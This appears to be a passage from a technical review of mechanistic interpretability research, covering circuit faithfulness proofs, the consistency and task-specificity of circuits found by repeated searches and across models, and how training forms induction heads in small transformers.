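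Finding the smallest circuit requires what Hadad and colleagues call blocking sets. Under a monotonic criterion, a blocking set is a group of parts whose removal breaks the full model. Every faithful circuit must contain at least one part from each blocking set, and the smallest group that does so is the smallest faithful circuit. The redundant routes A and B form a blocking set together, but neither does alone. Searching for blocking sets therefore reveals redundancy that single removals miss. But the smallest circuit includes only one of the two routes, so a circuit proven to be as small as possible can be incomplete.

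Hadad and colleagues tested their algorithms on small image networks. This table compares circuits checked only on sample images with circuits proved faithful for all inputs in $Z$, using zero ablation in both cases.

| Network | Parts in the model | Parts in sampled circuit | Sampled circuits that held throughout $Z$ | Parts in proved circuit | Time per proved circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
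| Aircraft taxiing | 8 filters | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 3 minutes |
| Handwritten digits | 31 neurons | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 10 minutes |
| Traffic signs | 48 filters | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 17 minutes |
| Everyday objects | 72 filters | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 50 minutes |

The proved circuits had a few more parts than the sampled ones, but they held everywhere in the region, while most of the sampled ones did not. The guarantee is still narrow. Each circuit covers the regions around three images, usually of one class, and the tolerance for the digits was 2 logits.

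Verifying the digit network took about 20 seconds per part. At that rate, one pass through the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small would take more than a week. Each check would also take far longer, because exact verification time can grow exponentially with network size. Text also lacks the continuous variation of images. Most vectors in a region around a token's embedding don't correspond to any token, so a proof over that region would cover many inputs the model never receives and might still leave out the nearest real alternative, such as "key" in place of "keys".

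## Whether each task has one circuit of its own

The tests in the previous section evaluate one circuit on one task, so they don't show whether other circuits would also pass or whether the model needs the same parts for other tasks. Researchers have checked the first by searching for one task's circuit repeatedly, and the second by removing one task's circuit while the model performed a different task.

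### Seventy-five circuits for copying

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues studied a task that can be solved in few ways. The model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words, and then the first five again. It should continue with the target, which it can do by finding the earlier occurrence of the five words and copying the word that followed. The corrupted prompt replaces the second occurrence of the five words with other random words, so the model has no earlier match to copy from.

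The researchers varied only how common the words were. They counted how often each word occurs in the training text of Pythia, a family of open models, and sorted the words into four frequency bands. In four conditions, all the words in a prompt came from one band, and a fifth condition mixed the bands. Rare words tend to be longer and to have capital letters, so the researchers used only lowercase words and matched the bands for length. They ran ACDC on three fresh sets of prompts for each condition in each of five Pythia models, with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and got 75 circuits.

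The researchers measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of edges they share divided by the number of distinct edges in the two combined. In the largest model, circuits for different bands had an average overlap of 0.37, which is the overlap of two 100-edge circuits that share 54 edges. Circuits for the rarest band were also larger, with 3.2% of the model's edges compared with 2.5% for the most common band. A researcher who ran the search once on each band could easily conclude that the model copies rare and common words in different ways.

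However, repeated searches on the same frequency band gave circuits that overlapped by only 0.39 in that model. Across the five models, circuits from the same band overlapped more than circuits from different bands by between 0.013 and 0.032. This difference was statistically reliable, so word frequency affects which edges ACDC keeps, but most of the variation appears even when frequency stays the same.

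The circuits also worked on each other's prompts. On average, a circuit's accuracy was only two or three percentage points higher on its own band than on the others. Makou and colleagues then kept only the edges that appeared in the circuits for at least three of the five conditions. In every model above 70 million parameters, this shared core recovered at least 99% of the full circuits' performance. It contained nearly all the previous token heads and induction heads expected to do the copying. Requiring an edge to appear in all five conditions was too strict, and in the largest model the remaining edges kept only 14% of the circuits' accuracy.

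The difference is larger in one direction than the averages show. In the largest model, circuits found on the two rarer bands got 92% of the common-word prompts right, but circuits found on the two more common bands got only 72% of the rare-word prompts right. The researchers attribute this to size, because the rare-word circuits are larger and contain most of the edges in the common-word circuits. Even so, the smaller circuits cannot fully replace the larger ones.

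Another test asks whether the edges outside the core do anything specific to one band. The researchers started with the edges found in all five conditions and added those that they classed as specific to one band. They then calculated

$$\text{transfer efficiency} = \frac{\text{average gain in accuracy on the other bands}}{\text{gain in accuracy on the circuit's own band}} .$$

In the largest model, the gains were 73.3 and 75.6 points, an efficiency of 0.97, and the efficiency was at least 0.81 in every model. These figures are hard to interpret because, in all five models, the gain on a circuit's own band equals the whole difference between the starting edges and the complete circuit, yet in another analysis from the same paper, edges unique to one band contributed almost nothing. The figures would make sense if the test had added every edge outside the starting set, including many that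 several bands share. A high transfer efficiency would then be less surprising, and the accuracy of whole circuits on other bands would be better evidence.

They also copied the residual stream at the last position from a prompt in one band into a prompt in another. In the four larger models, the output matched the first prompt's target at least 94% of the time, whichever bands they paired. But this figure is for the layer where the swap worked best, which was the last layer in two of the four models. By the last layer, the stream already contains the answer, so the swap would probably succeed even if the bands used different mechanisms.

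### Could the tests have found a real difference?

Finding no difference means little if the tests can't detect one, so Makou and colleagues trained small transformers on a task with two known mechanisms. The first token of each prompt determined whether the model had to copy from the prompt or ignore it and answer from a memorised table. In six of the models, disabling the attention heads after the first layer damaged only copying, and disabling the MLP blocks in those later layers damaged only the memorised answers.

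The same search then found very different circuits for the two rules. Their overlap was 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated searches on the same rule. A circuit for one rule got 58% of the other rule's prompts right, and guessing between the two rules' answers would get 50%. Adding the parts specific to one rule did not help with the other.

The tests can therefore detect separate mechanisms when one depends on attention and the other on MLP blocks. They might still miss two mechanisms that share most of their components, and such overlap seems more likely in an ordinary language model. They could also miss a circuit's advantage on its own band if it is smaller than 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. ACDC did not distinguish between token positions, so the tests could miss cases where the bands use the same edge at different positions.

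A smaller replication tested subject-verb agreement in sentences where a noun of the opposite number came between the subject and the verb. Circuits for different bands again worked on each other's prompts, and they overlapped about as much as circuits from repeated searches on one band. Circuits had a statistically reliable advantage on their own band in only one of the five models, where it was 1.9 points. Circuits for rare words were not consistently larger, so that part of the first result may be specific to copying.

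Frequency had one clear effect on the copying task, which was to delay the prediction of rare words. Under the logit lens, the final prediction appeared 78% to 90% of the way through the layers for rare words and 61% to 72% for common words. The researchers don't know why. The delay was the same in the full models and in the circuits, so two prompts can use interchangeable circuits and still differ in how the prediction develops.

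### Keeping whole components hides missing edges

The choice between edge-level and component-level tests also affects comparisons between circuits. Makou and colleagues took the edges that ACDC had found in all five conditions and scored them both ways. In the largest model, keeping only these edges gave an accuracy of 12%. Also keeping all the other outgoing edges of the same components raised accuracy by 85 points, to about 97%. In the smallest model, the increase was 22 points.

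The components were therefore nearly sufficient, but the listed edges were not. Comparing circuits by component-level accuracy alone could make them all appear to do well, even when some lack most of the edges they need.

### Why repeated searches disagree

The disagreement could arise because the search is unstable, with small differences between prompts determining which weak edges are kept, because several small circuits are equally good, or because the model itself contains several independent pathways. Makou and colleagues consider the first two explanations well supported and the third unproven. In the largest model, only 21% to 27% of the edges found on a band appeared in all three searches, yet circuits from one search worked as well on the prompts used for another.

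The researchers found that removing any one of the 75 circuits reduced copying accuracy to less than 0.5%, which is evidence against completely independent pathways. A second pathway with no edges in common should still have let the model copy, unless the corrupted activations disrupted that pathway too. It seems more likely that the circuits share an essential part and differ in less important edges. The researchers recommend running at least three searches and keeping only the edges that most of the searches find.

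Even an exhaustive search can find more than one circuit for the same task. Méloux and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Makou and colleagues, trained MLP networks on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are true or false. The networks were small enough to check every possible explanation. The researchers found multiple circuits that made no errors, multiple valid interpretations of a single circuit, and multiple algorithms that matched the same network in causal tests. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with the size of the network.

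This problem is called non-identifiability because researchers can't tell from the evidence which explanation is right. For example, a program can check whether exactly one of A and B is true by computing either "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". Both methods always give the same output, so a researcher has to compare their intermediate values with the network's activations, and a network with enough neurons may contain activations that match both. The toy networks show that many explanations can meet the usual criteria even when the search is complete, but not how many would meet them in an ordinary language model.

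Circuits may also differ because the prompts within a task differ. According to Makou and colleagues, Franco and colleagues (2026) traced a separate circuit for each indirect-object prompt in GPT-2 small, Pythia-160M and Gemma-2 2B. The circuits fell into families that depended on the sentence template, including the order of the names.

Franco and colleagues did not test whether a circuit from one family works on another family's prompts, so the families could be separate mechanisms or, as in the copying task, different sets of edges for the same mechanism. They also found that one name mover head can receive very different internal signals in different templates and still copy the name, so two circuits can contain the same head but use it differently.

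### Consistent components, specific neurons

A circuit that recurs on every prompt of a task may also be used for other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) separately measured how consistent circuits are within a task and how specific they are to it. They tested five models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 2 to 4 billion parameters, on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, indirect objects, multiple-choice questions about colours, and an easy and a hard set of school science questions.

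For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they scored every attention head and MLP block and kept the top 10% as that prompt's circuit. The task circuit $S$ contains the components that appear in at least half of these circuits. If $C_i$ is the circuit for prompt $i$ and $n$ is the number of prompts,

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|} .$$

If each prompt's circuit has 70 components and an average of 62 of them belong to the task circuit, reuse is 89%. Reuse would be zero if every prompt had a random circuit, because no component would appear in half of the circuits.

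To measure specificity, they compared the damage from removing a task's own circuit with the damage from removing the circuits of the five other tasks. With $\Delta_A^B$ for the drop in accuracy on task $A$ when they set the circuit of task $B$ to zero,

$$\text{specificity gap} = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5} \sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B .$$

Suppose a model loses 60 points on addition when its addition circuit is removed, and an average of 58 points when one of the other circuits is removed instead. The addition circuit then matters only slightly more to addition than the others do.

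They did all this with two scoring methods, EAP-IG and relevance patching, then repeated it with single MLP neurons instead of heads and blocks. The table gives the median reuse and the average gap.

| Parts | Scoring method | Reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | Relevance patching | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
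| Neurons | Relevance patching | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits made of whole components are therefore consistent but hardly specific, and the reverse is true of circuits made of neurons. The gaps were similar when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

In the Gemma models, the circuit size makes a small gap almost inevitable. Gemma 2 2B has 26 MLP blocks, and the circuits found with EAP-IG have about 24 components, almost all of them MLP blocks. Two circuits that each contain 24 of the 26 blocks must share at least 22. Removing either circuit leaves the model with only two MLP blocks, which would ruin nearly any task. But this overlap can't fully explain the small gaps, because the task circuits in the Llama and Qwen models shared only about half of their components, and the average gaps in those models were still between −0.6 and 2.7 points.

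The same arithmetic affects Li and Subramani's necessity results. They measured necessity by comparing the effect of removing a circuit with that of removing a random set of components from outside it, equal in size and with the same mix of heads and MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has too few MLP blocks outside the circuit to make up such a set, so the high necessity of its component-level circuits may reflect how many MLP blocks they contain.

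Removing only the components that belonged to one task's circuit and not to another's usually harmed other tasks at least as much as the task itself, even though these components should be the most specific to it. Addition was the exception. It lost 95% of its accuracy when its exclusive components were removed, while the other tasks lost an average of 25%.

Results from the indirect-object task may help explain why neurons rarely recur across prompts. Removing the neurons that did recur left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani found the same in Gemma 2 2B with features from a sparse autoencoder. Removing the 256 features common to at least half the prompts did not affect accuracy, but removing each prompt's own most important features greatly reduced the probability of the right name. They conclude that the common features represent the sentence template, while those that select the name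 differ from prompt to prompt.

Such a circuit could still carry out one procedure on every prompt. A neuron that responds to "Mary" is useful only when Mary is in the sentence, and another neuron would do the same job for "Alice", but the reuse score counts the two as unrelated. Feature circuits were about a tenth the size of neuron circuits. Overall, they were about as specific and only somewhat more consistent, with an average reuse of 17%, compared with 9% for neurons in the same model.

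Component-level circuits depended more on the scoring method than on the task. EAP-IG and relevance patching found circuits for the same task with an average overlap of only 0.23, while EAP-IG's circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. One reason is that EAP-IG selected far more MLP blocks in some models, and these blocks appeared in the circuits for every task.

For neurons, the overlap between methods was even lower, at 0.16. The overlap between tasks was usually near zero, except for the two sets of science questions, so here the task did make a difference. But the low agreement between methods is a reason not to treat either list of neurons as showing how the model itself divides work among its neurons.

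### What related tasks have in common

Several earlier studies took shared components as a sign of a shared algorithm. The 2023 study *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* compared two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, identifying indirect objects and naming the colours of objects, and found that their circuits shared about 78% of their attention heads. Lan and colleagues (2024) found a common subcircuit for continuing sequences of numerals, number words and months. In Llama-2 7B, Dutta and colleagues (2024) split a chain of reasoning into subtasks and kept only the heads they had identified for induction. The model retained more than 90% of its accuracy on every type of subtask.

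Li and Subramani object that a component may appear in two tasks' circuits either because the tasks use the same algorithm or because the model needs that component for every task. Comparing two related tasks can't distinguish these explanations, so researchers also need an unrelated task for comparison. In Li and Subramani's data, addition shared many components with science questions, although it is hard to think of an algorithm that would suit both. Overlap between related tasks is therefore evidence of a shared algorithm only if it exceeds the overlap between unrelated tasks.

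Some of the results meet this standard. The two sets of science questions overlapped most at both levels. With relevance patching, the colour questions also overlapped strongly with the science questions, probably because all three sets are multiple-choice.

Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied operations that edit strings and found that similar operations had overlapping circuits, along with parts specific to each operation. They could also combine circuits to represent more complex operations. The combinations are better evidence than overlap alone that the circuits have recognisable functions, because components that the model needs for every task wouldn't explain why a combined circuit performs the right new operation. But Makou and colleagues point out that the comparison was between whole components, so two operations might use the same component through different edges.

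Ferrando and Costa-jussà (2024) compared the circuits for subject-verb agreement in English and Spanish in Gemma 2B. They found similar circuits, including a direction for singular and plural that did not depend on the language. They ran only one search per language, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference would also appear between two searches in English.

### One task in three models

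A task could also have only one circuit within each model, but a different one from model to model. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) compared Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. Pythia and OLMo are dense models trained on different text. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model that uses about 1 billion of its 7 billion parameters for each token.

Xu chose attention heads by where they attend. In the indirect-object task, for example, the candidate name movers attend from the last position to the right name more than to the wrong one. Xu replaced the outputs of each group of heads with their averages and measured the change in how often the model ranked the right answer first. As a control, Xu did the same to random heads from the same layers.

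The other tasks were greater-than, continuing a sequence such as the days of the week, and recalling which city each of two people lives in. For each task and model, the table gives the group of heads whose removal did the most damage and the resulting change in accuracy, in percentage points.

| Task | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | Previous token heads (−82) | S-inhibition heads (−32) | Name movers (−18) |
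| Greater-than | Heads attending to the starting year (−69) | None with a clear effect on accuracy | Previous token heads (−6) |
| Next in sequence | Heads selected for this task (−38) | Heads selected for this task (−81) | Previous token heads (−58) |
| Who lives where | Heads attending to the right city, without attention sinks (−16) | Previous token heads (−32) | Previous token heads (−38) |

Xu concludes that no two of the 12 cells have the same main group of heads with the same size of effect. This conclusion depends heavily on the condition about size. Previous token heads come first in five cells, and for the question of who lives where, removing them does similar damage in OLMo and OLMoE. The same selection rule also finds the most important heads for sequences in Pythia and OLMo. Some of the effects are also uncertain. The OLMo heads for sequences are all in the first layer, where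 removing five random heads lowered accuracy by an average of 58 points.

The differences are clearest for indirect objects. Removing the previous token heads lowered accuracy by 82 points in Pythia but raised it by 6 points in OLMo and 26 in OLMoE. In Pythia, removing the candidate name movers alone raised accuracy by 7 points, even though they attend to the right name. Removing the S-inhibition heads alone lowered it by 33 points. Removing both groups lowered it by 53 points and made the wrong name slightly more likely than the right one. The name movers seem to matter more when the S-inhibition heads are missing, as backup heads would.

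In OLMoE, removing the S-inhibition heads reduced the logit difference between the two names from 3.95 to 0.95 but left accuracy unchanged, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed the heads' contribution.

The tests identify groups of heads rather than whole circuits, because they leave out MLP blocks and don't trace edges. Two models could therefore use the same sequence of steps but rely mostly on different heads. The tests do show that a head's attention pattern is a poor guide to its importance in another model. The labels from GPT-2 small can suggest which heads to test, but the test has to be repeated in each model.

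Models with the same architecture can behave differently. Xu reports that a 124-million-parameter GPT-2 prefers the right name to the wrong one only 57% of the time, far less often than the GPT-2 small that Wang and colleagues studied. Xu probably tested a different trained model, since *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (Xu, 2026) lists a GPT-2 of that size trained on FineWeb, a newer collection of web text.

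Other comparisons found more agreement between models. According to Makou and colleagues, researchers in 2024 found consistent indirect-object circuits across Pythia models of different sizes. Other researchers found heads that move one step along an ordered sequence, such as from "Monday" to "Tuesday", in several model families. These studies looked for the same role in each model, and a role can recur even if the heads that perform it are in different places.

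### Shared parts with particular roles

A component shared by all tasks may still do something different in each one. Li and Subramani found 17 components that belonged to all six task circuits in Llama-3.2-3B. Fourteen were MLP blocks, whose roles they did not investigate, and three were attention heads. One head was mainly an attention sink, with most of its attention on the beginning-of-text marker. But a head in layer 15 focused much of its attention on the information each task required, with 34% on the digits in addition problems, 47% on the true-or-false values in logic problems, and 47% on the names in indirect-object sentences.

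If this head helps retrieve relevant information in all three tasks, removing it would harm performance on all of them, and the specificity gap would be small. The head would still belong in an explanation of each task, because what it retrieves depends on the prompt. Li and Subramani suggest that such reuse could help models generalise, since a model that has learned to retrieve information in one context can apply the same operation in another.

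This method also defines a circuit only by its components, so it would count two tasks' circuits as identical even if they connected the same heads and MLP blocks through different edges or used them at different positions. A small gap therefore shows that removing whole components is a poor way to remove one capability without damaging others, but it doesn't prove that the model computes both tasks in the same way.

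Models can also use different parts to carry out the same algorithm. For *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, Xu trained the same 51-million-parameter design six times from different random starting weights. Each model learned to repeat a secret code that appeared earlier in the text, and each used different attention heads. In one model, four heads in the first layer attended back to the code. Removing these heads lowered accuracy from about 96% to 20%, while removing four other heads from that layer had no effect.

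Some of the differences between the six models are only differences in numbering. The heads in a layer have no natural order, so head 3 in one model may correspond to head 14 in another. To find out whether the models use the same algorithm, researchers would have to compare what the heads read and write, and the order in which those operations connect.

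## How training joins the stages of a pathway in small models

The circuits described so far come from fully trained models. Training lowers the loss in small steps, and it isn't obvious how this can produce a pathway with several stages, because each stage is of little use without the others. In small models, researchers can follow the process closely, and in the simplest ones they can derive it from equations.

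Most of this work uses the induction circuit, which continues "A B … A" with B.

### The induction circuit

If a text contains "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches "Mrs" again, a model with an induction circuit will predict "Dursley", even if the name was not in its training data. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) defines an induction head by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and it raises that token's logit. Random tokens make the test stricter because the model can't use memorised pairs.

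The head needs a partner in an earlier layer. On "A B … A" the circuit works like this:

1. At B, a previous token head attends to A and copies information about A into the residual stream.
2. At the second A, the induction head forms a query for A. The key at B matches, because the stream there now contains A as well as B.
3. The induction head copies B to the last position and raises its logit.

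The embeddings of B and the second A share nothing that a first-layer head could use to connect them, so the circuit normally needs two layers of attention.

Induction can also cause mistakes. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening paragraph of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter". Once their models had learned induction, they became better at completing "The Dursleys", which appears several times, but worse at predicting "Potter" in that first "Mrs Potter".

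Gradient descent adjusts weights only according to their effect on the current loss. The induction head has no key to match until the previous token head copies information about A to the position of B, and that information doesn't help predict the next token until the induction head uses it. If neither head lowers the loss alone, it seems that training should build neither.

### Why training can build stages that need each other

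A small calculation gives part of the answer. Let $a$, $b$ and $c$ be the strengths of three stages. The circuit's output is their product, and the correct output is 1:

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - abc)^2, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial a} = -bc\,(1 - abc).$$

The gradient on $a$ contains the product $bc$, so it is small when the other two stages are weak. If all three strengths are 0.1, the gradient's size is 0.01 × 0.999, or about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ rise to 0.5 while $a$ stays at 0.1, its size is 0.25 × 0.975, or about 0.24. The same small change to $a$ then lowers the loss about 24 times as much.

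The gradient is small at the start but not zero, so each stage grows slightly, which increases the gradients on the other two. The table shows gradient descent with very small steps from a starting value of 0.1. Time is the number of steps multiplied by the step size.

| Time | Strength of each stage | Product | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.499 |
| 5.0 | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.492 |
| 8.1 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 0.383 |
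| 9.5 | 0.9 | 0.729 | 0.037 |

The loss falls by little more than 1% in the first half of this period, and most of the fall comes in the last 1.4 units of time. The stages grow from the start, but to someone who saw only the loss, the model would seem to learn nothing for a long time and then learn the task suddenly. With starting strengths of 0.01, the wait would be about ten times as long. If all three strengths started at exactly zero, every gradient would be zero and training would never begin.

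The plateau disappears if two of the stages already work. With $b = c = 1$, the gradient on $a$ has size $1 - a$, so the loss falls fastest at the start, and $a$ goes from 0.1 to 0.9 in only 2.2 units of time.

However, the formula treats the three stages alike, so it can't explain why one stage would develop before another. To explain the order, the calculation has to include what attention heads do before training. An untrained head still produces an output, because its attention weights must sum to one. It attends about equally to every token and returns roughly their average.

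### Why the output stage comes first

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that reads $N$ item-label pairs, then one of the items again, and must answer with that item's label. The vectors for items and labels are new in every sequence, so the model can't memorise the answers.

The first model was a fairly standard transformer with two attention layers, one head per layer and no MLP blocks. After training on eight pairs per sequence, its weights had a simple structure. The first layer attended to the previous position, the second layer attended based on what the first had retrieved, and the output layer reproduced the token that the second layer retrieved.

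For their proof, Muşat and colleagues simplified the model further. Each attention layer appends its result to the stream instead of adding it, so information from different layers never mixes. With vectors of length $D$, the model has $28D^2$ weights, which is 7,168 for $D = 16$. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training can change these weights in only 19 independent ways, whatever the size of the model.

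The proof uses symmetry. Rotating all the item and label vectors together leaves the distribution of the data unchanged, so the average gradient must also stay the same. A block of weights that no rotation changes must be a multiple of the identity matrix, so a single number describes it. Blocks that deal with positions need up to two numbers, because each label's position vector is a rearranged copy of its item's position vector.

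Only three of the 19 numbers became large in training, and together they form an induction circuit:

- $\alpha$ sets how strongly each label attends to its own item in the first layer.
- $\beta$ sets how strongly the final item attends, in the second layer, to the label that retrieved the same item.
- $\gamma$ sets how strongly the output layer reproduces the label that the second layer retrieved.

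When Muşat and colleagues let only these three numbers change, the loss followed almost the same curve and even fell slightly earlier. The other 16 therefore don't seem to help the circuit form.

**The output weight.** All weights start at zero, so both layers attend equally to every available token. The second layer gives the final position an average of $2N$ vectors, and one of them is the right label. This average is a poor prediction, but it is slightly better than predicting zero. The output weight therefore has a gradient from the very beginning, while $\alpha$ and $\beta$ have none. As long as attention stays uniform, their equations give

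$$\frac{d\gamma}{dt} = \frac{1 - \gamma}{N}.$$

With 100 pairs, $\gamma$ starts to grow at a rate of 0.01. Learning can start from exactly zero here because untrained attention passes on a little of the right answer. In the product calculation, starting at exactly zero would have stopped all learning.

**The second layer.** Once the output layer reproduces whatever the second layer retrieves, attending more to the right label lowers the loss. To find that label, the second layer needs a key that contains the item. The untrained first layer supplies a faint one. Each label averages over all the tokens before it, including its own item. The first item makes up the whole average at its own label, a third of the average at the next label and a fifth at the one after that, so each item leaves its strongest trace at the right place. At the last label, however, its own item makes up only $1/(2N-1)$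 of the average. While $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are small,

$$\frac{d\beta}{dt} \approx \frac{\gamma}{2N^2}.$$

One factor of $N$ comes from the faint key, and the other from the right label being only one of the $2N$ tokens that share the final position's attention.

**The first layer.** Stronger attention in the first layer would make the key clearer, but that helps only if the second layer uses the key. For large $N$ their equations give

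$$\frac{d\alpha}{dt} \approx \beta\,\frac{d\beta}{dt},$$

so $\alpha$ grows more slowly than $\beta$ until $\beta$ reaches 1.

Muşat and colleagues count a weight as having emerged when it passes ½. They proved that, for large enough $N$, $\gamma$ always emerges first, then $\beta$ and then $\alpha$. The time $\gamma$ takes to emerge grows in proportion to $N$, and the times for $\beta$ and $\alpha$ grow in proportion to $N^2$. Training therefore builds the stages of this pathway in the reverse of the order in which the model runs them. In experiments with different numbers of pairs, the weights emerged in the predicted order and the measured times grew as predicted.

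An approximate solution of their equations for 100 pairs gives these times:

| Event | Time | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| $\gamma$ reaches ½ | 70 | 0.996 |
| $\beta$ reaches ½ | 9,700 | 0.995 |
| $\alpha$ reaches ½ | 17,000 | 0.995 |
| The loss begins its steep fall | 25,000 | – |

The threshold of ½ is a convention, and the circuit doesn't work yet when the last weight passes it. At that point, the final position still puts only about 0.5% of its attention on the right label, hardly more than on any other token. The weights have to grow several times larger, which happens quickly because $\alpha$ and $\beta$ now strengthen each other. In the approximate solution, the time before the loss falls is about $2.5N^2$, so the quadratic dependence on context length doesn't come from the choice of threshold.

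### What the proof assumes

The limit of 19 numbers requires these assumptions:

- All weights start at exactly zero, as an approximation to small random values.
- Every training step uses the average gradient over the whole data distribution, with no sampling noise.
- Rotating the items and labels, or the position vectors, doesn't change the distribution.

The proof about order and timing adds several more:

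- Only $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ can change.
- Training is continuous instead of moving in steps.
- All item, label and position vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other.
- The question is always about the last pair.
- A token can't attend to itself, which is unusual but simplifies the algebra.

The model also has no MLP blocks or separate value matrices, and its loss is the squared distance from the right label instead of the usual loss on probabilities.

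Assuming that the question is about the last pair removes a difficulty. If it were about an earlier pair, every later label would also contain a trace of the item, and the second layer would have to tell the right label from many weaker matches. The circuit did form when the researchers asked about random pairs, but the proof of the order doesn't cover that case.

The result on context length may help explain why some data make induction easier to learn. In natural language, a rare word often appears several times in a short passage. Muşat and colleagues suggest that this clustering could act like a shorter context, though they leave the idea to future work.

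### The same order on text-like data

Bietti, Cabannes and colleagues (2023) had already found this order by experiment in *Birth of a Transformer*. They generated sequences of characters in which each character usually followed the previous one with the same frequencies as in Shakespeare's plays. But within each sequence, each of a few trigger characters always had the same successor, which changed from one sequence to the next. In one sequence, "a" might always be followed by "b" and "t" by "s". A model can learn the ordinary pairs from the training data as a whole, but it can predict what follows a trigger only by looking back in the same sequence.

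A two-layer transformer predicted the character after a repeated trigger with over 99% accuracy when the triggers were the same in every sequence, and 95% when they varied. A one-layer transformer reached about 55%.

To see what each stage learns, Bietti and colleagues froze most of the two-layer model at random values, including its embeddings. They trained one attention matrix in each layer and the output matrix of the second layer. A matrix can store pairs of vectors as a sum:

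$$W = \sum_{i,j} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j u_i^{\top}.$$

Long random vectors are nearly at right angles to each other, so multiplying $W$ by $u_i$ returns mainly the vectors $v_j$ stored with it, plus a little noise from the other pairs. The first attention matrix has to pair every position with the one before it. The second has to pair each trigger with the copy of it that the first layer writes at the next position. The output matrix has to pair each retrieved character with its own logit. For each matrix, the researchers measured the share of pairs in which the right partner scored highest.

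They then froze some of the matrices for the first 300 steps. The attention matrices learned nothing until the output matrix had been trained, while the output matrix learned its pairs even with random attention. Those pairs weren't enough for good predictions, but they gave the attention layers something to improve. The second layer also learned more easily with the first frozen than the first did with the second frozen. Training both together worked better still, possibly because each helped the other.

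The output matrix can learn from an average for much the same reason as in Muşat and colleagues' model. Suppose a trigger appears 12 times in a sequence of 256 characters and is followed by "b" each time. If all 65 distinct characters were equally common, "b" would appear about four times. The average over the sequence therefore contains more "b" than usual, and the output matrix can raise the probability of the right answer by reproducing what is common in the average.

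Bietti and colleagues also proved that gradient steps can produce the circuit, but in their proof they train the matrices one after another in this order. The proof shows that the order works, but the evidence that training tends to follow it comes from the freezing experiment. Muşat and colleagues complement the proof by letting all three weights change together and deriving the order from their equations, though for simpler data and a simpler model.

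When Bietti and colleagues trained everything together, the model learned the ordinary character pairs before it learned induction. Fewer or rarer triggers delayed induction, apparently because the output matrix had fewer examples to learn from. Triggers that changed between sequences also delayed it, but there the attention matrices seemed to be the slow part.

The first layer learned to look back one position much sooner in training for tokens near the start of the sequence than for later ones. The researchers think this is because the circuit needs only one earlier occurrence of a trigger, and the first usually comes early, so looking back is more useful there.

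### Supplying one stage during training

Researchers can test more directly which stages hold each other back by supplying one of them from the start and seeing how the rest of training changes. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) did this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* with a method they call clamping. At every training step, they replaced chosen activations with those of a working stage, while gradients still flowed through the rest of the model. Earlier studies of this kind had mostly intervened on finished models or saved checkpoints.

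Their models read two images of handwritten characters, each followed by a label. They then read another image of one of the two characters and had to give that character's label. The researchers used 50 characters and five labels, and reassigned the labels in each sequence.

Accuracy soon levelled off at 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among the five labels. The model had learned to choose from the two labels in the context, but not to tell which one was right, and it usually gave both about the same probability. Then the loss fell suddenly and accuracy rose to 99.99% as the induction circuit formed. The model did about as well on characters it had never seen, so it hadn't simply memorised the sequences.

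The plateau would follow from the order that Muşat and colleagues found, because an output stage that works when attention is spread evenly would reproduce both labels equally. However, the first-layer heads also affected the output directly at this point in training, so the plateau may not come from the circuit's output stage alone.

For the clamping experiments, Singh and colleagues kept only one head in the second layer:

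| Supplied from the start | Left to learn | Change in the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 200,000 steps |
| Attention to the previous token | Everything else | Much the same |
| The whole first-layer stage | Matching and copying | Plateau, then a fall lasting about 75,000 steps |
| Copying | The first layer and matching | Short plateau, then a fall lasting about 50,000 steps |
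| The first layer and copying | Matching | Close to a smooth exponential curve |
| The first layer and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential curve |

They conclude that three subcircuits interact to produce the sudden fall in loss. The first attends to the previous token and copies it forward, the second matches the query with the right key, and the third copies the label to the output. Earlier explanations mostly left out the third because copying seemed easy.

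The results resemble the product calculation, in which the plateau disappears only when one stage is left to learn. Singh and colleagues used a version with three vectors instead of three numbers, based on earlier work by Jermyn and Shlegeris (2022). The comparison is incomplete because they isolated matching and copying in these experiments but not the first layer.

Supplying the attention to the previous token changed little, possibly because the context was short. With only two pairs, the untrained first layer already gives the previous token a substantial share of its attention, whereas with 100 pairs that share would usually be tiny.

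Singh and colleagues also used clamping to find out why some data delay the circuit's formation. With more characters, the model was slower to learn matching but not copying, and with more labels, it was slower to learn copying but not matching. Both changes delayed the fall in the full model's loss, so the researchers could not have identified the stage responsible from the loss alone.

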